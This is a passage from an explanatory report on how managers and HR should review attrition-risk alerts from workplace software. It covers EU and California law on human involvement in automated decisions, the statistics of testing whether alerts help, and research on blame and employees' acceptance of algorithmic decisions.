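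A human decision-maker offers little protection against discrimination if they see the recommendation first. Ana's manager also sees too few alerts to notice whether the scores are biased against a group, so the analytics team has to check for that.

Software can also help without recommending anything. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 18% more likely to start work, although professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results.

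Applicants interviewed by AI were also 17% more likely to start and still be employed after 30 days. That is almost the same as the increase in people starting, so those hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as the others. The transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the decision. Recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, but they did not rely on the interviews uncritically and put more weight on the standardised test when deciding.

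The AI interviewer gave recruiters evidence and left the conclusion to them, whereas Ana's manager receives a prediction about her before anyone has spoken to her. Her company could leave more of the judgment to her manager by asking the manager to write down which team members seem likely to leave, and why, before the alert arrives. The manager could then compare that opinion with the alert, and the company would have a record of what managers think without the software's influence.

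### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

An override is most likely to help when the manager knows a specific fact that the software lacks and that affects whether the action will work. The store manager who knows about the school run has such a fact. A recruiter with a good feeling about a yellow applicant may have one too, but the job-test data suggest that, on average, recruiters don't. The table applies this test to reasons Ana's manager might give for refusing the pay review.

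| Reason | Is it a good one? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "She had a rise last week" | Yes, the software is using old data | Look at the payroll |
| "She wants a new project, not money" | Probably, if she has said so | Ask Ana |
| "She would never leave" | Weak, since managers are often surprised | Compare the manager's past predictions with what happened |
| "I need the money for someone else" | It may help the team but doesn't answer the suggestion | HR compares both cases |

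The first two reasons can be checked immediately, and they are also the ones the company can use to improve its software, by correcting the payroll data or adding a way to record that an employee wants a new project. The third deserves some weight if the manager has a good record. The last is about how to divide a budget, where the manager's own interests are most likely to affect the decision.

It is much harder to establish whether overrides improve results overall. Suppose managers refuse 60 suggested pay reviews in a year, and the company grants a random 30 of them anyway. If about a third of these employees would normally resign, the margin of error on the difference in resignation rates between the two groups is about 24 percentage points, so only a very large effect would show up in one year. Amazon could run a similar test on thousands of shifts and get an answer within weeks, but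 Ana's company would need many years of data or the records of many employers.

Until then, the company has to rely on the reasons managers give for overriding suggestions. It can let an override stand once someone has checked the fact behind it, and ask for a second opinion when a manager offers only a general impression. It should also read a sample of the suggestions that managers accepted, because a manager who agrees with everything never has to give a reason.

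## What the law requires of the human decision

A manager who accepts every suggestion without reading it may put the company in breach of the law, because a manager's signature does not always make the decision count as a human one. Courts and regulators in the European Union and California consider whether the software's output had already determined the decision, and what the person did before approving it.

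How much the law requires of the person deciding depends on what the employee could lose. Suppose the dashboard makes three suggestions about Ana: that her manager talk to her about her career, that the company refuse her a promotion because she will probably leave, and that it dismiss her. Suppliers do not advertise the last two, but an employer could base them on the same risk score, as Wilneida Negrón warned about layoffs.

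### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

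In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a manager click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

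The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring German court, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either the bureau or the lender. The bureau would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

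The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This matters for Ana, who may not know she has a score.

In her case, one employer holds the score and makes the decision, so it can answer for both. The reasoning probably still applies, because an employer could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having someone sign the decision. But someone would have to show that the company relied heavily on the score. Suppose 40 candidates for promotion had scores above the limit and the company refused 38 of them. If it also refused 95% of low-scoring candidates with similar appraisals, the score may have changed nothing. If it refused only half of the low scorers, the score probably decided the outcome for about 18 of the 40.

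### What the GDPR expects of the reviewer

In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that for several drivers the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

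Treating a manager's silence as approval is even harder to defend. Suppose the dashboard removes Ana from the promotion list unless her manager objects within five days, and the manager is on holiday. Nobody has considered her case, even if company policy names the manager as the decision-maker.

Employers can seldom rely on the exceptions. The authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse consent to someone who pays their wages. They also read "necessary for a contract" narrowly, so an employer that could use a less intrusive method is unlikely to qualify.

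If a decision does fall under Article 22, Ana can ask how the software reached its result. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. A formula alone is not enough, so Ana's company could not simply send her the weights from its logistic regression.

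### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have stated when an employer may automate a significant decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to an automated one. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

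The two versions are logically close, since allowing something "only where" certain conditions hold also bans it everywhere else. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and might be less strict with a list of permitted cases. The more practical change was on contracts, where the Commission wanted an employer to be able to call automation necessary even if a human could have made the same decision. An employer could then argue that it needs software to set a thousand annual pay rises, and the argument would not fail just because managers used to set them.

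Member states resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate. A later draft from May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again starts from a person's right, but its explanatory notes still indicate that an employer may automate a decision that a human could also make, and should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

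The current Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a new text. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position and that negotiations could start once the Parliament had agreed its own.

### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions stops applying once a human is properly involved, but the EU's AI Act also covers software that only assists a human. The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems intended for decisions about pay and other terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, or for monitoring and evaluating workers.

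Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a decision, are exempt. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and estimating whether Ana will resign is profiling. A dashboard intended to suggest pay reviews from such estimates is therefore very likely to be high-risk. The classification applies to the whole system, so the duties would also cover its suggestion to have a conversation. A product that only reminds managers to talk to everyone on their team would probably not be high-risk.

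The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The Act also explicitly requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. This is a sensible precaution, since recruiters in experiments readily accepted an AI's choices. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so it does not oblige an employer to have a second person approve what Ana's manager decides.

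The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work
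- tell individuals when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them

Hewlett-Packard's practice of not telling employees about their "Flight Risk" scores would not satisfy these rules. Ana would also gain a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms her, even if a human made it.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would depend on were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

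Even after the delayed start date, the duties will apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. A company that bought its dashboard in 2026 may therefore not have to comply until some time after that date. HR suppliers update their products often, and employers and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant.

The same amendments weakened employers' general duty to train staff who use AI. Employers must still take measures to support staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The separate requirement that competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems is stricter and matters more for Ana's manager.

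Another change may help the analytics team check whether alerts are wrong more often for some groups. The European Union extended a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to employers that use high-risk systems. It lets them process this data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The company could already use gender and age for such checks under the GDPR's ordinary rules, because they are not classed as sensitive.

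### Stricter rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to naming a human decision-maker. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must make any decision that restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account or contract, or causes equivalent harm. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply with reasons.

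The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform must not punish them for doing so. These rules apply only to labour platforms, so they do not cover Ana or Amazon's warehouse managers, whose overrides the company's planners wanted to reduce. If Ana were a courier for such a platform, a human would have to make any decision to dismiss her. Refusing her a better post would require a human decision only if the harm were comparable to that of dismissal, and having a conversation with her would not require one.

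In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces, including a requirement that a human decide on dismissals and changes in pay. The Commission may refuse the request if it gives reasons. The request creates no duties for Ana's employer.

### How California arrived at SB 947

California's legislature passed its first bill on the subject, SB 7, in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He objected to "unfocused notification" requirements that would have covered even harmless tools, and wanted to see how new privacy regulations worked first. Senator Jerry McNerney then introduced SB 947, which dropped the requirement that employers warn workers before using such software. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

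The bill as introduced would have threatened Ana's dashboard. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) describes a ban on software that tries to predict employees' future behaviour, including their risk of leaving. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a later draft still banned "predictive behavior analysis", whether or not a human made the final decision. That draft also restricted using data about individual workers to set their pay, which could have affected the suggested pay review.

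Neither restriction remains in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces. The text bars an employer from using software to infer traits such as race or religion, or to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". An employer may not, for example, use software to identify likely union organisers and then dismiss them, but may still use it to predict that Ana will resign.

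The law is less clear on whether the company may act against Ana because of the prediction. Employees have a legal right to resign, so her lawyer could argue that refusing her a promotion because she might leave punishes her for having that right. The company would answer that she has not exercised it yet. No court has ruled on the point, and the legislature probably had other rights in mind.

*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that a separate law from the same week bans using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. The ban could affect software that scores people by mood. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons.

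### Solely or primarily

SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on software for discipline or dismissal decisions. An employer that relies primarily on the software's output must have a human corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The law does not define "primarily" or "solely". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* raised the same problem with SB 7, noting that it was unclear where "primarily" became "solely". A manager who reads Ana's appraisals, speaks to her and would have dismissed her without the software has clearly relied on something other than its recommendation. A manager who only checks the recommendation for obvious mistakes could be relying on it either primarily or solely.

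The corroboration test is also fairly weak. The reviewer may use appraisals, personnel files, work samples, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses, or may just use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because a scanner recorded few packages. A reviewer who looks at the same scans would catch an arithmetic mistake but might not learn that the scanner was broken. The California Legislature's March 2026 analysis of the bill, *SB 947*, describes a stricter version that requires an "independent investigation" whenever software merely assisted the decision.

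The press release on the bill's passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), still describes human verification whenever software assists. The final text requires corroboration only when an employer relies primarily on the software.

An employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss an employee must give the employee a separate written notice at the same time as the decision. The notice must state, in plain language, that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output. It must also name a contact, explain the employee's right to a description of their own data, and say that the employer may not retaliate. The final law does not give the employee a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

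Public officials are mostly responsible for enforcement. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed workers' right to sue under the act and gave them a description of their data instead of a copy of 12 months of it. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. That is a hundredth of what a resignation costs Ana's company, although a civil action can also bring punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Once the authorities show that software made the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. A company that kept no record of the manager's reasons would struggle to prove this.

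A union contract can replace these rules if it explicitly waives them, sets out pay and working conditions, and offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

### The California privacy agency's test

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out that SB 947 adds to earlier rules. The most relevant are the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which cover hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Employers already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

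Technology substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If nobody meets all the conditions, the employer has to tell employees beforehand, explain the software's role on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

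The privacy agency's test for human review is more demanding than anything in SB 947, but if a reviewer meets it, the agency's regulations do not cover the decision. Under SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on the software must still give the employee a notice, even if its reviewer is fully qualified.

### Three suggestions about Ana

The table shows how these rules would apply to Ana if she worked in the EU (first two rows) or in California (other rows).

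| Rule | Career conversation | Refused promotion | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Too minor to fall under it | Probably unlawful without real human review, unless an exception applies | Unlawful without real human review, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Trained overseer and information for staff, if the system is high-risk | The same, and Ana can probably ask for an explanation | The same, and Ana can ask for an explanation |
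| Privacy agency's regulations | Not a significant decision | Extra duties unless a reviewer passes the test | Extra duties unless a reviewer passes the test |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Not covered | Not covered unless it is a form of discipline | No sole reliance; corroboration and notice if the software is the main basis |

The law requires little of a manager before a conversation, but the risk score that prompted it is still personal data. In the EU, Ana can ask her employer for the data it holds about her, and the response should include the score. A manager who presents the conversation as spontaneous may later have to explain why the software had flagged her.

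The refused promotion is the easiest case to get wrong, because the refusal may happen before anyone notices. Suppose the software removes candidates with high resignation scores, including Ana, and sends the remaining names to a panel, which interviews them carefully. The panel exercises real judgment about those candidates, but the filter made the decision about Ana, and under the reasoning in SCHUFA the panel's later work would not remedy that. The company could avoid the problem by letting the panel see every candidate and leaving the resignation score out of the file.

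SB 947 is little help to Ana because it does not mention promotion. If her manager denies her a promotion as punishment, she could argue that the denial is a disciplinary decision. Otherwise, a Californian employee has to rely on the privacy regulations and on discrimination law, which applies whether a human or software made the choice.

Employment law also applies to a dismissal. Most EU countries require an employer to have a valid reason, and a 20% chance that Ana will resign anyway is unlikely to count as one. Many Californian employees have no such general protection, so SB 947 may be the main check on how the company uses the score. A reviewer could confirm that she has gone 26 months without a pay rise and earns less than the median for her grade. Those facts support the prediction but do not give the company a reason to dismiss her. The statute requires the reviewer to corroborate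 "the decision", which suggests that confirming the score is not enough, though regulators have not yet said so.

### Manager or HR

None of these laws specifies whether the human should be a line manager or an HR professional. The AI Act's criteria are competence, training and authority, the privacy agency's are similar, and SB 947 refers only to "a human". The reviewer under SB 947 could even be the manager who wanted to dismiss Ana, since the text does not require independence.

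The employer can choose who decides, but that person needs both the authority to change the outcome and more information than the score. Ana's manager can only request a pay review, so the manager's agreement cannot serve as human review of HR's refusal. Review by an HR professional who has the authority but sees only the score would not be enough either. If the company wants HR to decide on promotions, HR has to obtain the manager's account of Ana's work and be free to act on it. If it wants managers to decide, it has to train them to read the scores and let their overrides stand.

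Data protection law also limits how many people should see Ana's name. Under the GDPR, an employer may use only the personal data it needs for a purpose and must keep that data secure, so sending every alert to both the manager and the whole HR department would be hard to justify.

In some countries, employers cannot decide alone how to use these dashboards. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. A German employer might have to negotiate with the council over who receives resignation alerts and what they may do with them.

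## Records, responsibility and appeal after the decision

A court, a works council or Ana may later ask why the company acted as it did, and the company can answer only from what it recorded at the time. It also needs those records to learn whether alerts help and whether managers or HR handle them better.

### What to write down

A useful record of Ana's case might look like this.

| Record | Ana's case |
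|---|---|
| Suggestion | 3 March, model version 4: 20% risk, career conversation and pay review suggested |
| What the manager saw | The score and two reasons, but not colleagues' pay; opened on 5 March |
| Decision | Accepted the conversation and declined the pay review on 7 March |
| Reason for the override | "She wants a new project, not money" |
| What the company then did | Conversation on 10 March, new project from April |
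| Outcome | Still employed a year later |

The software has to save a copy of what the manager saw, because the dashboard keeps changing. If a manager relies in March on the wrong date for Ana's last pay rise, and payroll corrects it in June, the manager will look careless unless there is a saved copy. The manager should also record the reason for the decision before anyone knows the outcome, because once someone has resigned, it is easy to misremember having had doubts. One line is enough, and it should leave out Ana's health and family, because she may ask to read it.

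The record needs separate entries for what the manager decided and what was actually done. If Ana's manager requests a pay review, HR refuses it and Ana resigns, her resignation doesn't show whether a rise would have kept her. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that records may not even show that anyone intervened. The paper is mainly about medicine, but a chat about Ana's career over lunch is just as easy to leave out of the record.

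### How acting on an alert spoils the data

If Ana stays because of the new project, her alert looks like a false alarm. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction changes the outcome it was meant to forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route planner that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that it becomes congested.

In the earlier example, 72 of the 204 alerts (35%) were right. If managers' actions keep 24 of those 72 people, only 48 resign, and the share of alerts that appear right falls to 24%. The company might scrap the software because it seems to have got worse, even though its alerts led managers to prevent 24 resignations.

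A manager's response can also make an alert look right. If a manager gives Ana duller work because she is expected to leave, the duller work may lead her to leave. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that such effects can make a model's measured performance misleadingly high.

Refitting the model to the new data makes the problem worse. If the company has been giving rises to engineers who had waited two years, those engineers now leave less often, and the refitted model assigns a low risk to a two-year wait. The alerts stop, so the rises stop and the engineers start leaving again. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate a subtler problem with a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score can settle at 30%. It is then accurate, but only because the patient gets milder treatment than a 50% risk would call for.

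One technical remedy is to give the model its own earlier predictions as an input. In simulations, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that this corrected predictions the model had got wrong. But the results depended heavily on the rule for acting on a prediction, and the same model could push outcomes in different directions. An employer wants Ana to stay, which is a different aim from predicting correctly whether she will.

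### A group without alerts

A more reliable remedy is to withhold alerts from the managers of some randomly chosen teams. The software still calculates the scores for these teams but hides them. If 35% of flagged people resign when the alert is hidden, compared with 24% when their manager receives it, the model is as good as before and the alerts prevent about 11 resignations per 100 people flagged. The company should choose whole teams, because a manager who gets an alert about one person may start treating the others differently.

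The comparison group must be set up deliberately. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who call it a holdout set, also insist on this. The alerts that managers ignored are no substitute, because managers may ignore an alert when they know the person is happy, and those people would have left less often anyway.

If Ana's company held out 25 of its 125 teams, it would have about 41 hidden alerts a year, and the 35% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Holding out more teams would make the figure more precise but deprive more people of any benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total burden of this approach grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of people the score covers. An employer eight times as large would bear four times the burden, or half as much per employee, so the burden per person is greatest for small employers.

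The ethical objection is that the company has good reason to think some people in this group will leave, and deliberately does nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a project in which the problem is starker. Researchers listed 100 people at risk of homelessness but did not change how rental assistance was allocated, because they wanted to test the predictions before planning a randomised trial of the assistance. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services.

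Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that without a holdout set, everyone's scores become less accurate. Also, nobody knows beforehand whether the alerts will help, and the phone company's well-meant offers drove customers away. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Once a company knows that its alerts help, it should shrink the holdout set and change its members regularly.

The company should also tell staff or their representatives that it withholds some alerts at random. It should never withhold anything it owes people. If Ana is underpaid under the company's own rules, HR should correct her pay whether or not the alert about her was withheld.

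### Comparing two arrangements

The same method can test whether alerts should go to managers or to HR. Suppose 12% of employees resign each year under one arrangement and 10% under the other. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. The number of employees it needs in each group is roughly

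n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two resignation rates, and 2.8 reflects the chosen power and significance level. Here, n is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,830.

That calculation assumes each person's resignation is independent of everyone else's, but people in the same team share a manager and a workload, so their decisions are related. With teams of ten and a within-team correlation of 0.02, the company has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.18, which gives about 4,520 people per group and just over 9,000 in all.

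Ana's company could put 500 people in each group, so it would need about nine years. By then it would have changed its software and many of its managers. In one year, the smallest fall it could expect to detect would be from 12% to about 6.5%. A test that finds no significant difference would therefore not show that the two arrangements work equally well.

An employer can get a clearer result by comparing only the people the software flags. Suppose one arrangement prevents 20 more resignations a year per 1,000 employees, all of them among the 204 people flagged. Their resignation rate would fall from 35% to 25%, and detecting this would take about 340 flagged people per group, or a little over three years of alerts. But this comparison would miss any harm to people without an alert, such as neglect by their managers. If only five HR professionals handled one group's alerts, the result would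 also depend heavily on those five.

A firm with 100 employees will never have enough resignations of its own to answer the question. Its supplier could run the same test across many customers, and nine or ten companies the size of Ana's would be enough to get a result within a year. Meanwhile, small firms can check things they can observe sooner, such as whether managers open alerts and whether the reasons they give for overrides are true.

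### Blame without control

If Ana resigns after her manager followed the software's advice, people may blame the manager, who barely controlled the decision. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises the idea as excessive responsibility falling on the nearest human operator.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found some support for this in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or another human. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing indicated who was at fault. Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being the employee.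 This was probably because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

These cases were imaginary, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Other experiments found different results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. It also cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

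People's sense of responsibility depends on whether they had a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let them choose from all six possible actions, or from just four, two or one. Those with a single option felt less responsible when the drone crashed, while having two options instead of six made no significant difference. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all could not save the drone.

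Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". If Ana's manager can only approve a pay review or ignore the alert, the manager cannot propose the new project instead. The manager may then feel little responsibility for the decision, while colleagues still hold the manager responsible. A button marked "suggest something else" would give the manager a real choice.

### The software as an excuse

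Managers can also use the software to avoid responsibility for a decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested whether people are more likely to leave a decision to an algorithm when it is unpleasant. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to assess software engineers for either promotion or dismissal. Participants could leave the task to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were. In the dismissal group, 25% did so, compared with 21% in the promotion group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm's past errors had a larger effect, halving the share who used it from 30% to 15%. The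 participants faced no real employees, so the experiment shows only that people do not automatically use an algorithm to avoid blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* similarly cites experiments in which people were reluctant to let algorithms make decisions that affected others.

Managers may not shift much blame by saying they followed the dashboard's recommendation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who followed advice to act generously were given slightly more of the responsibility when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human, by under 3 points out of 100. People did not punish a decision-maker less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

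According to *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the consulting firm BCG's summary of a Harvard Business Review article, a study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors and took less responsibility for errors when the researchers presented an AI as an employee. Matthew Kropp of BCG told Fortune (2026) that people were "passing the buck".

The March draft of the source, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), supports a narrower claim. The researchers surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. In the experiment, 813 of these managers each had 20 minutes to find errors in five documents supposedly written by an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

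On average, the label made no significant difference. It mattered only for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. When these managers believed that an AI employee had written the documents, their accuracy score was 16% lower than when they believed an AI tool had. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. BCG's summary does not mention that the effect was limited to this group. If the 23% share also holds for the experiment, there were only about 60 such managers per label, so the estimates are rough.

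These managers also asked for a second review more often, in about 72% of cases compared with 50%. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Wiles as saying that they were "kicking it down the road". A kinder explanation is that the experiment paid managers for requesting a review if they had missed more than half of the errors, so those who had checked less well had more reason to ask.

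Wiles recommends that a named person own each AI agent and answer for its errors, which is sensible even if the effect is smaller than reported. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes one manager's organisation that had an agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake, although an agent cannot be disciplined.

Ana's dashboard needs more than one owner, because several people control different parts of the decision. The analytics team should answer for a wrong start date, HR for refusing a justified rise, and the manager for ignoring what Ana had said. The company should judge each of them on what they knew at the time. A 20% risk of leaving meant that Ana would probably stay, so a manager who declined the pay review and then lost her may still have decided well. If the company investigates only the overrides that end in a resignation, or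 counts every override as a failure, as Amazon's planners came close to doing, managers will learn to accept every recommendation.

### Google's promotion model

At Google, the committees of senior engineers who decided promotions refused to let software make those decisions. Prasad Setty, who founded the company's People Analytics team, described this in a 2014 talk reported by Quartz and again ten years later in SHRM's *In First Person*. The committees met every six months to consider hundreds of nominations. Setty's team built a model from past cases and found that it could decide about 30% of them with 90% accuracy.

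The engineers hated the idea, although the team had expected them to welcome the time saved. Setty recalls them saying they did not want to "hide behind a black box" when someone asked why they had not been promoted. Google never used the model to make promotion decisions. The senior engineers did want to understand better which factors mattered, so that they could train new committee members.

The 90% figure measures agreement with the committees, whose decisions may have been wrong or biased. If the model had decided 300 of 1,000 cases, about 30 engineers would have received a different decision than a committee would have made. The engineers' explanation is also the one most flattering to them, since they may simply have wanted to keep their power over promotions. Setty's accounts include only the views of the people who decided, not those of the candidates.

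### What employees accept

Evidence is mixed on whether the people affected consider AI fairer than human judgment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which employees considered AI performance evaluation fairer and more accurate than the average human manager, and other research in which applicants considered AI screening of CVs less fair than human decisions. The comparison with an average manager may explain part of this difference, because an employee with a bad manager has less to lose from being evaluated by software.

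In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured how much such features matter relative to accuracy. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems with randomly chosen features and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

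| Change | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation on request from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent check for bias | 6.8 |

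They valued a human decision about as much as a large gain in accuracy. But they only slightly preferred a human who sees every application to one who sees only those the AI has passed. They may not have noticed that under the second system, no human considers the people the AI rejects.

People valued an appeal about equally at every error rate. They may want to be heard even if the decision stands, or they may doubt that appeals to a bad system work. The choices were hypothetical and the appeals were free. Ana cannot apply elsewhere as easily as a job seeker can, and may keep quiet about a system she dislikes. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply, so an absence of complaints does not show that people accept the software.

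### What makes an appeal work

Human approval of the original decision is not a substitute for an appeal. Wang and colleagues point out that the reviewer may defer to the software, and that the person affected cannot make anyone review the decision again. They also cite older experiments in which having a say made people feel more fairly treated even when it could not change the result. An employer could therefore run an appeal process that employees like even though it never corrects a mistake.

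Ana cannot appeal if HR refuses a pay review she never heard about, so the company should tell her about refusals even where the law does not require it. She also needs to see the facts behind the decision, such as the date of her last rise, so that she can show if any are wrong. She cannot disprove a 20% risk of leaving in the same way, because even staying for a year would not prove it wrong. An appeal should therefore let her challenge both the data and the use of the score, for instance by arguing that her chance of leaving has nothing to do with whether her pay is fair.

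The speed of an appeal also matters. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. If Ana appeals against a refused promotion, the company should keep the post open until it has answered her, because a corrected decision is little use if someone else already has the job.

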